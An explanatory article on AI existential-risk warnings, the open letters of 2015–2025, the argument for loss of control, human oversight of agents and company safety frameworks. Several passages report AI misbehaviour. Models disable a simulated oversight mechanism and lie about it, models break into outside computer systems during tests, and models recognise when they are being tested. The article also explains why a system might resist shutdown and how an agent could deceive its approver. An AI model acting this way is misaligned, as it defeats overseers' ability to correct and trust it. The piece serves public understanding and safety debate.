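# Warnings that AI could harm humanity, and what companies do to keep humans in control

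## What the warnings say and what they ask of companies

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study of how AI systems could do harm and how people can prevent it. Its most disputed subject is whether humans could permanently lose control of them. The concern is older than the AI industry. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from humans, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Less than a decade later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that people would be unable to stop them.

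Since 2014, more and more of the warnings have come from people with a stake in the technology. Frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their chief executives now say publicly that their products could do grave harm, so they have to answer for what their own companies do to keep people in charge.

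### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014 that AI was probably the "biggest existential threat" to mankind (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*). He was also leaning towards "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level", according to a longer quotation in *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, a post by CSER, a Cambridge research centre.

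The physicist Stephen Hawking followed on 2 December, telling the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race" (*Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*). He argued that such a machine would redesign itself ever faster, while slow biological evolution held humans back. Researchers now call this recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which in turn speed up further progress. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, was more hopeful in the same article. He expected people to remain in charge "for a decently long time", though he acknowledged that nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than us would help us, sideline us or destroy us.

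Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates joined them on 28 January 2015 (The Fiscal Times, 2015). Answering questions on Reddit, he said he was worried about superintelligence, which means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* gives his full answer, which is milder than its reputation. Gates expected machines to take over many jobs first, which he thought would be good if people managed it well, and he placed the danger a few decades after that.

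These were brief remarks by famous men who were not AI researchers. The researchers spoke in an open letter, which *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced on 11 January 2015. The letter came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had held in Puerto Rico the week before. The signatories listed under *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) include Hawking, Musk, the three founders of DeepMind, and the leading academics Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Gates is not among the prominent names.

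The signatories asked for more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial". They emphasized benefits such as an end to disease and poverty, and they asked no company to stop or slow down. The letter was easy to sign because a company could then carry on as before. Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory and who rejects the idea that machines would want to preserve themselves, also signed. Within days, Musk gave $10 million for research grants, a gift that Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, recorded on 15 January.

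### The argument for loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The case that this could happen has four steps:

1. AI systems become more capable, perhaps far more capable than people.
2. People give them more freedom to act.
3. The aims that a system pursues may differ from those that its developers intended.
4. People may then be unable to correct the system, because it can defeat their attempts.

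The conclusion depends on all four, so a critic has to reject only one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries. It divides the same issue into three conditions: a system has the capabilities to undermine control, it tends to use them that way, and its environment gives it the opportunity.

Almost everyone accepts that AI has grown more capable, but researchers disagree about how capable it will become and whether recursive self-improvement will speed up its progress. To escape control, a system would have to combine hiding its behaviour from monitors, carrying out long plans and resisting attempts to regain control. In a February 2026 review, Bengio and colleagues found only rudimentary forms of these behaviours, mostly in laboratories. In one experiment, researchers told models to reach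 a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Bengio and colleagues judged that agents still failed on longer tasks and that existing systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control.

That judgement now looks dated. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems belonging to outside organisations during tests, ABC News reported. Some observers cautioned that people had switched off some of the guardrails. Nobody lost the ability to shut the models down.

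The second step is the least controversial, because people are already taking it. Companies now sell agents, which are AI models that take a series of actions with tools, such as running code or using websites, to reach a goal. How much harm an agent could do depends on how critical the systems it works with are, what it can access and what it is allowed to do. A customer service chatbot has few opportunities to do harm, but an agent with a cloud computing account could rent machines and copy itself onto them, if it had the skill. Companies have a commercial incentive to give agents more freedom, but people still make that choice, so this is the simplest step to refuse.

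The third step concerns alignment, or how far a system's behaviour and aims match what its developers and users intend. Misalignment can arise without anyone intending harm. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game, and during training the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that spot instead of to get the coin, and the researchers could not have told the difference from its training scores. Misalignment can also start from a poor measure of success. In another experiment, human feedback made models better at convincing people that their answers were right without making the answers any better.

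So systems can learn the wrong aim. Whether mistakes like the coin grow into stable aims that a capable system will pursue against opposition is a much harder question, and one that Bengio and colleagues say the evidence cannot yet settle. (Talk of a system's "aims" here describes its behaviour. The argument does not require a machine to be conscious.)

Most of the disagreement is over the fourth step, the argument that a system with a goal will tend to resist shutdown because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. LeCun objects that a machine has no survival instinct unless somebody programs one. The standard reply is that it does not need one, since staying on is useful for almost any goal. Other critics accept that systems will tend to resist shutdown, but expect people monitoring them to notice dangerous behaviour and stop it in time. However, models now regularly recognise when they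 are being tested, so good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use.

Definitions also affect how alarming the risk looks. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and by that standard it has never happened. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it more broadly as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A brief episode could meet the European definition without coming close to meeting the first. Experts who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether an incident counts as loss of control. Some experts also consider human extinction plausible, while others find the whole scenario implausible.

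### Misuse and concentration of power

Public warnings often mix loss of control with two other dangers. One is misuse, where people use AI to do harm. In 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, very probably from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. The danger there came from the people directing the AI, whereas in the July 2026 break-ins the models went beyond the task that anyone had given them.

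The other danger is concentration of power. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, distinguished it from loss of control when he addressed the United Nations Security Council in September 2026. According to Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, he worried that a single company, country or individual could use powerful AI to impose its interests on everyone else.

A measure that addresses one of these dangers may do nothing for the others. Suppose a company built a model that always obeyed and that anybody authorised could switch off at any moment. Loss of control would no longer be a concern, but the model would also obey a terrorist with access to it, and its owner would hold as much power as before, or more. The dangers do sometimes overlap. Someone could deliberately instruct an AI system to escape human control, and a society could hand over so many decisions to AI that it gradually loses control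 without any system resisting.

When researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 specialists about 24 AI risks, misuse of AI for weapons and cyberattacks ranked among the five with the highest expected severity. Rai reports an estimated 12 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years, even with practical countermeasures. The study counted either more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion as a catastrophe, so the figure doesn't estimate the chance of extinction.

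### What the warners ask for

People who accept the warnings can want quite different things from companies. The least demanding is more research, which was the request in 2015. The signatories of a 2023 open letter wanted a pause in training the most powerful models. In a 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute and its co-signatories went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably.

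Pacing means slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for this in a September 2026 essay. Pacing is the hardest request to verify. An outsider can see whether a company has stopped training a model, but can't tell whether it has slowed down without knowing how fast it would otherwise have gone.

Outside checks would change who judges the risk without limiting the speed of AI development. One such check is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. Musk has suggested that rival companies test one another's models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an international standards body that could certify powerful systems, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, wants laws. These proposals can work together, and a person may support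 several while opposing any pause or ban.

### Four points of control inside a company

A company can keep people in control at four points. The first is its own chain of command. Someone must be able to refuse a profitable launch or customer, and it matters whether that person answers to the chief executive, a board or the shareholders.

Developers next train and test the model, trying to instil the intended aims and looking for dangerous abilities. They then decide whether to release it. For this decision, many companies rely on a safety framework, a set of published rules that tie a model's capabilities to required safeguards. These rules mainly use capability thresholds, which are defined levels of dangerous ability at which, under the framework, the company must strengthen its safeguards or halt. A company may also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that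 a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025, mostly without being legally required to.

The last point is control over what a system does in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) recommends several layers of protection, so that a failure in one need not be fatal. It also recommends that society at large prepare, because prevention inside companies has gaps. The points do not always come in this order. One of the models in OpenAI's July incident acted on the outside world while still in internal testing, before anyone had decided to release it.

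### Human in the loop and human on the loop

Control in use comes in two basic forms. Take a household that lets an agent pay its bills.

With a human in the loop, an action does not happen until a person approves it. For example, an agent prepares an electricity bill payment, then sends its owner a permission prompt asking for approval. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The agent pays the bill, and the owner sees the payment on her phone and can halt the next one. If she falls asleep, the first setup leaves every bill unpaid, while the second lets the agent pay them all, including a forged invoice.

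Each form has a weakness. An owner who faces thirty prompts a week will soon tap "yes" without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. An owner who only watches may notice the forged invoice only after the money has gone. Bengio and colleagues say in the *Singapore Consensus* that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, and they favour a mixture. Singapore's guidance for companies reserves approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that the user has set. Under that guidance, the household agent might pay the usual electricity bill by itself but ask before sending money to a stranger.

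Both forms depend on a working way to stop the agent. Bengio and colleagues use the term interruptibility to mean that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. A "stop" button inside the bill-paying program offers weak protection if the agent can rewrite the program. A freeze at the bank is better because the agent does not control the bank.

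Approval can also fail when the agent itself is misaligned. The owner usually knows only what she reads in the approval prompt, which the agent may have written. If the agent describes the forged invoice as the electricity bill, she can read the prompt carefully and still approve the wrong payment.

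## The open letters of 2023 and 2025 and the replies to them

Outsiders have no authority over how a company trains, tests or releases its models, so they often press for change through open letters. The 2015 letter required no sacrifice from companies. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model on the market, the Future of Life Institute published a letter that asked much more of them.

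### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable pause that covered every important developer, and for governments to impose one if the companies could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit them. Systems that followed the rules would have to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI development could continue. The letter also asked governments to create new regulators, track large pools of computing power, and establish liability for harm that AI causes.

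The pause would have been hard to follow in practice because the letter gave no way to measure how powerful a model is, and developers mostly learn this by testing a model after they have trained it. A company could therefore begin a training run without knowing whether it was breaking the pause. A cap on computing power would have been easier to check. The signatories came close to proposing one when they quoted OpenAI's remark that leading developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of computing power for new models, and replied that the time to do so was now.

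More than 1,100 people had signed when Fortune (2023) reported the letter on 29 March, and 27,565 had by 5 May. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and three DeepMind researchers. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic do not appear among the prominent names. Pranksters added some fake signatures early on, after the text leaked, and the Future of Life Institute (2023) had to tighten its checks. Yann LeCun, whose name appeared on the early list, said publicly that he had not signed and disagreed with the letter's premise.

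No frontier company announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. Google announced a new model in May, and Anthropic and Meta released theirs in July. Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company that month. The Decoder later concluded that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace, which seems right. No company released a model clearly better than GPT-4 during those six months, but that is probably because such models take a long time to build.

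### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, did not sign the pause letter. He had worked at Google for a decade, and he told *The New York Times* in an interview published on 1 May 2023 that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he resigned. The same day, after some readers took his departure as an attack on Google, he said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, which he thought had acted very responsibly.

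His main reason was that he no longer expected machines to take 30 to 50 years or longer to overtake people. In interviews that month he explained that thousands of identical copies of a digital model can each train on different material and then pool what they have learned by copying numbers to one another. People have to pass on knowledge through language, which is far slower. He also worried about nearer dangers, including a flood of false images and text, lost jobs and autonomous weapons.

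Hinton stayed silent until he resigned, so a list of signatures may not include everyone who agrees with a letter. An employee who has not signed may disagree with it, or may not want to embarrass an employer.

### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

Hinton did sign the next statement. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published it on 30 May 2023, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Its single sentence says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and puts that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *Statement on AI Risk* explains in its preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the organisers wanted to show how many experts shared that concern.

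This time the company heads signed: Altman for OpenAI, Demis Hassabis for Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei for Anthropic. Bengio, Bill Gates, executives from Microsoft and more than 100 professors of AI also signed. LeCun and Meta's leadership did not. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, and so avoided the problem of fake signatures.

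The heads of the frontier companies could sign because the sentence contains no request to companies. People who wanted to halt AI development could agree with it, and so could those who wanted to build the most powerful model first to make it safe. The comparison with nuclear war suggests treaties and inspections, but the signatories did not say which of these they would accept for themselves.

Companies made promises in the following months, but none of them slowed down. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, gave the White House voluntary commitments to test models before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks. Anthropic published the first of the safety frameworks in September, and governments held their first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England in November. It is uncertain how much of this the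 statement brought about, since the White House had already called in several chief executives on 4 May, weeks before they signed it.

### The 2025 call for a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute published another text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*). Its signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that it would be developed "safely and controllably" and there was "strong public buy-in".

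The pause proposed in 2023 would have ended after six months whether or not anyone had learned to control the technology. The 2025 proposal sets no end date and requires those who want to build superintelligence to persuade scientists and the public first. Russell, who signed it, said he saw it as a requirement for adequate safety measures, like those other dangerous technologies already face, rather than a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense.

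The statement does not specify who would decide that scientists agree, or how much public support would be enough. It is also unclear what counts as superintelligence. The statement's preamble defines it as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, but the announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), requires it to outperform them only on most such tasks. A model that beat everybody at science and programming but not at comforting a child could meet the second definition but not the first.

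The signatories were an unusually mixed group. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, and so did the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, an adviser to the Pope on AI, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. The number of signatories had reached 71,390 by late July 2026, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

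Inside the industry there was little support. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) listed six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, with nobody from the leadership of any of the three. At Meta and xAI no one had signed. The exception among company heads was Peng Zhang, who runs the Chinese developer z.AI. So the three chief executives who had put their names to a warning of extinction did not put them to a ban on the systems that might cause it. (A milder request drew far more staff: 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which concerns tools for slowing AI development.)

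The institute also published a poll of Americans to show that the public was on its side. Sixty-four per cent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 73 per cent wanted robust regulation. Only 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not support that figure, because the other 95 per cent would include anyone without an opinion. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

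The leading companies carried on much as they had in 2023. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each released a more capable model in November 2025, and Microsoft announced that it would also pursue superintelligence.

### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

On 6 November 2025, two weeks after the call for a prohibition, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI and a co-founder of DeepMind, announced a plan to build very advanced AI that would always work for people and stay within limits (*Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, 2025). He did not mention the call, but he addressed the same worry. He put the point more strongly in a piece for Project Syndicate, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), where he wrote that such AI must "forever remain unequivocally subordinate to humanity".

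His promise about human control rests on two design choices. Microsoft would build systems for particular fields, such as medicine or energy, instead of one system that beats people at everything, and these systems would have "real restrictions on autonomy". He ruled out an unbounded, highly autonomous system, and one that could improve itself endlessly towards whatever purpose it arrived at. He wrote that Microsoft was not building superintelligence "at any cost, with no limits", and told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission".

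Suleyman acknowledged that a system that keeps improving would need to be contained and aligned forever, and that every laboratory and government would have to take part. He said he had met nobody with a reassuring answer about how to guarantee safety. Yet he also described humanist superintelligence as AI that "can't open a Pandora's Box", which amounts to guaranteeing its safety.

Specialisation is supposed to bridge this gap, and might for some products. A system that reads a patient's records and suggests a diagnosis has few ways to escape human control. But the first product on Suleyman's list is an AI companion for everybody, a general-purpose agent that would help its owner to learn, act and get things done. Much of the safety argument does not apply to such an agent.

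The essay also gives outsiders nothing to check. Suleyman did not say which actions would need a person's approval, which test result would make Microsoft stop, or who outside the company would verify any of it. His main evidence is a diagnostic system that solved 85 per cent of a medical journal's hardest cases, compared with about 20 per cent for doctors. That result does not show whether people can control the system.

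He promised to explain more over the following months and years. In December 2025 he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing a system that threatened to run away from people. This was a firmer commitment than any in the essay, but it still had no test for when it would apply. The closest thing to a testable rule is in Microsoft's safety framework of February 2025, which already counted advanced autonomy among the abilities that call for stronger safeguards.

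The announcement also had a commercial side. Microsoft had just renegotiated its contract with OpenAI, and the new terms allowed it to pursue human-level AI independently. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described the new team as a sign that the company meant to catch up in an expensive and crowded race. Suleyman rejected talk of a race, but his essay ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs and mentioning Microsoft's newest computing cluster.

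### Is extinction plausible?

LeCun thinks the worry is premature. Besides his objection about survival instinct, he argues that language models learn mainly from text and lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and real planning, so making them bigger will not produce superintelligence. In May 2024 he wrote that before anyone urgently works out how to control machines smarter than people, somebody should have at least a hint of a design for one smarter than a house cat. He compared people worried about AI to people in 1925 demanding safety rules for transatlantic jets. He argued that engineers could not have made jets safe before inventing the turbojet, and that they then made flying safe through years of refinement.

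The comparison with aircraft is the stronger part of this argument because it does not depend on what today's AI models can do. But it assumes that engineers can learn from failures. After an aircraft crashes, investigators study the wreckage and engineers make later aircraft safer. If people permanently lost control of an AI system, engineers would have no chance to build a safer one. LeCun can answer that the first failures would be small, as they have been so far.

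His remark about the cat is less convincing now, because an agent that can break into a company's computers is dangerous even if it understands a living room worse than a cat does. If AI systems take over AI research, there may also be less time between the hint of a design and the finished machine than there was for aircraft. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that 20 of the 25 researchers interviewed named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more doubtful than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth.

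Other critics question the details of extinction scenarios. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) challenges three parts of the argument for extinction: an intelligence explosion, superintelligence and lethal misalignment. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, examined one commonly suggested route, an engineered virus. He told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that designing a virus on a computer is only the start. Someone must then assemble it in the right order, at the right temperature and in the right surroundings, he said, and one misplaced piece ruins the whole. He added that if biology were as easy as the scenario assumes, drug design would be easy too.

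Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied in the same article that a superintelligent system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. But this reply assumes the ability that is in dispute. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects to this kind of argument. Evidence must be able to disprove a scientific claim, she said, and it is hard to see what would disprove a prediction about a machine that can overcome any obstacle. Her criticism is stronger against confident forecasts that everybody will die than against the narrower claim that systems may resist correction, which researchers have begun to test.

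### The evidence behind the estimates

People on both sides quote percentages for the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in July 2024 that these estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Forecasters of human extinction through AI have no similar events or accepted theory to work from, so they can rely only on personal judgement. No one can check how good their forecasts are either, because human survival is consistent with both a 1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

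Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using probability estimates to justify costly restrictions, but they do not claim that the risk is zero. A defender of the warnings can accept nearly all of this and still point out that governments prepare for nuclear war without a reliable estimate of its probability. Without reliable estimates, nobody can show that the risk from AI is small enough to ignore.

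The most quoted numbers come from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group carried out its latest survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. The group invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI research venues in 2023. It received 2,052 answers, a 10 per cent response rate, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

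*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the English wording of the main question in the 2023 round, which was about the probability that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. A minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

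Newspapers often report these answers as the chance of extinction, but a respondent who expected people to survive under the permanent rule of machines would also have given a high number. Answers to other questions also varied greatly with the wording. Researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When they were asked about a very similar event, when machines could take over every occupation, they gave 2098, which is 56 years later.

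Nine out of ten people did not answer, so it also matters who did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Worried researchers might also be keener to reply, although AI Impacts tries to prevent this. Its *FAQ* says the group paid respondents and kept the topic vague in its invitations, so people did not know in advance that they would be asked about catastrophe. Without such precautions, self-selection can have a very large effect. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to a slightly altered version of the question.

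Even if everyone who did not answer the AI Impacts question had put the risk at zero, the average would still be between 1 and 2 per cent, which is more than most people would accept for a disaster on that scale. This calculation accounts for possible bias in who replied, but it does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because averaging many researchers' guesses still produces a guess. The survey shows what AI researchers believe, but they have no special training in forecasting the fate of civilisations.

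Between 43 and 46 per cent of respondents thought that scenarios in which a powerful AI has badly set goals or AI causes a catastrophe deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83 per cent for false information such as deepfakes. They split almost evenly on the pace of development over the next five years: 34 per cent preferred a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of a catastrophe at several per cent and still worry more about other problems.

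All of these AI Impacts answers predate the events of 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a newer poll, by the outlet Cybernews, of only 103 researchers. Of these, 30.4 per cent found it highly plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and almost four in ten wanted to slow the most advanced systems.

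### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The first footnote of the pause letter cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Within days, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on the paper replied that the letter focused on hypothetical future minds and overlooked what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking other people's data. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks.

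Some of the disagreement is about priorities. The essay *Big bang, low bar*, written in reply to *Nature*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. By this reasoning, critics cannot dismiss extinction merely by calling it unlikely or speculative. A difficulty with this principle is that anyone can demand attention by inventing a large enough disaster.

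Part of the charge, that warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms, is a causal claim that can be tested. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

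Hoes and Gilardi split participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Another read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of *The New York Times* to keep them consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years and how serious they would be. If warnings about extinction distract people from immediate harms, the group that read about extinction should rate those harms lower than the group that read nothing.

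The table shows the change in average ratings among people who read the existential headlines, compared with the group that read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will appear significant by chance. An asterisk marks the effects that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for this.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
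|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

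The headlines raised people's worry about existential harm by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Worry about immediate harm mostly rose slightly or stayed the same. It fell by 0.42 in the second study, as the critics would predict, but that fall narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the rating rose a little in the larger third study. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

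This is good evidence against a simple version of the charge, that frightening headlines crowd other worries out of readers' minds. But people read five headlines once, answered straight afterwards, and could rate every harm as highly as they liked. A minister with one bill to pass, or a foundation with one budget to spend, has to choose which harms to address. Critics such as the *Nature* editors were worried mainly about choices like these, which the experiments do not test.

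In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and similarly found that public concern rises when the message is about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They argue that talk of extinction has not mobilised the public for long. If so, people who warn of extinction have more reason than their critics to talk about nearby harms instead.

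### The charge of regulatory capture

The remaining criticism concerns motives. One suspected motive is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. On 16 May 2023, two weeks before he signed the extinction statement, Altman asked the US Senate for a new agency that would license the most capable models. Large companies could absorb the burden of licensing, but it could force out small companies and developers who give their models away. In October 2023 LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of this kind of lobbying. LeCun then worked for Meta, which gave its models away and had its own interest in the outcome. A related suspicion is that warnings of extinction help sell AI by making it sound powerful, and the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy.

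Altman answered that regulation should apply only above a threshold of capability, which would spare small firms and weaker models. A better answer is that Hinton gave up his job at Google before he signed, and most of the professors had no AI company to protect. The theory could explain why the company heads signed a sentence in 2023 that required nothing of them, but it cannot explain the 2025 call for a prohibition, which would have hurt the leading companies most and which their chief executives did not sign.

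That pattern does support another suspicion, that executives prefer warnings to rules. Three weeks after the extinction statement, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI law. Still, a bad motive would not make a warning false. The best an outsider can do is give less weight to people who profit from being believed, and some insiders agree. Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed the risks in a series of filmed interviews described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. When the conversation turned to marketing, she encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her salary.

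## Company safety frameworks and the promise to stop

No company paused in response to the open letters, but most of the leading ones have promised in writing to hold back a model they cannot make safe enough. They made this promise in or alongside their safety frameworks, where they also decide what counts as safe enough.

### How a framework works

In a safety framework, a company names a danger, such as biological weapons, and sets a capability threshold for it. The company then tests new models, applies stronger safeguards to any that cross the threshold, and holds a model back if the safeguards are not ready.

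Anthropic has gone through these steps with chemical and biological weapons. The July 2026 edition of its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, sets the threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, the company promises to use classifiers, programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. It also promises to protect the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

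Testing how dangerous a model is proved difficult. In a February 2026 post on its framework, Anthropic (2026) said that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. The results did not show that the risk was high either, because a model that answers exam questions well may still be of little use in a laboratory. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models come out before such studies end. It had already switched on the stronger safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution.

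A company can readily resolve doubt this way when the safeguards impose little burden, as Anthropic says these did. It is more tempted to interpret an unclear test result in its model's favor when a safeguard would delay the launch by months, because it also wants to sell the model.

### From the White House to Seoul

Seven companies made the first joint promises, the eight White House commitments, in July 2023, and nine more had joined a year later. They promised to test their models, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and report what their models can and cannot do. None of the commitments required a company to hold back a model that had done badly in its tests.

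Governments obtained a stronger promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text and lists sixteen signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. They agreed to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep its risks below those thresholds.

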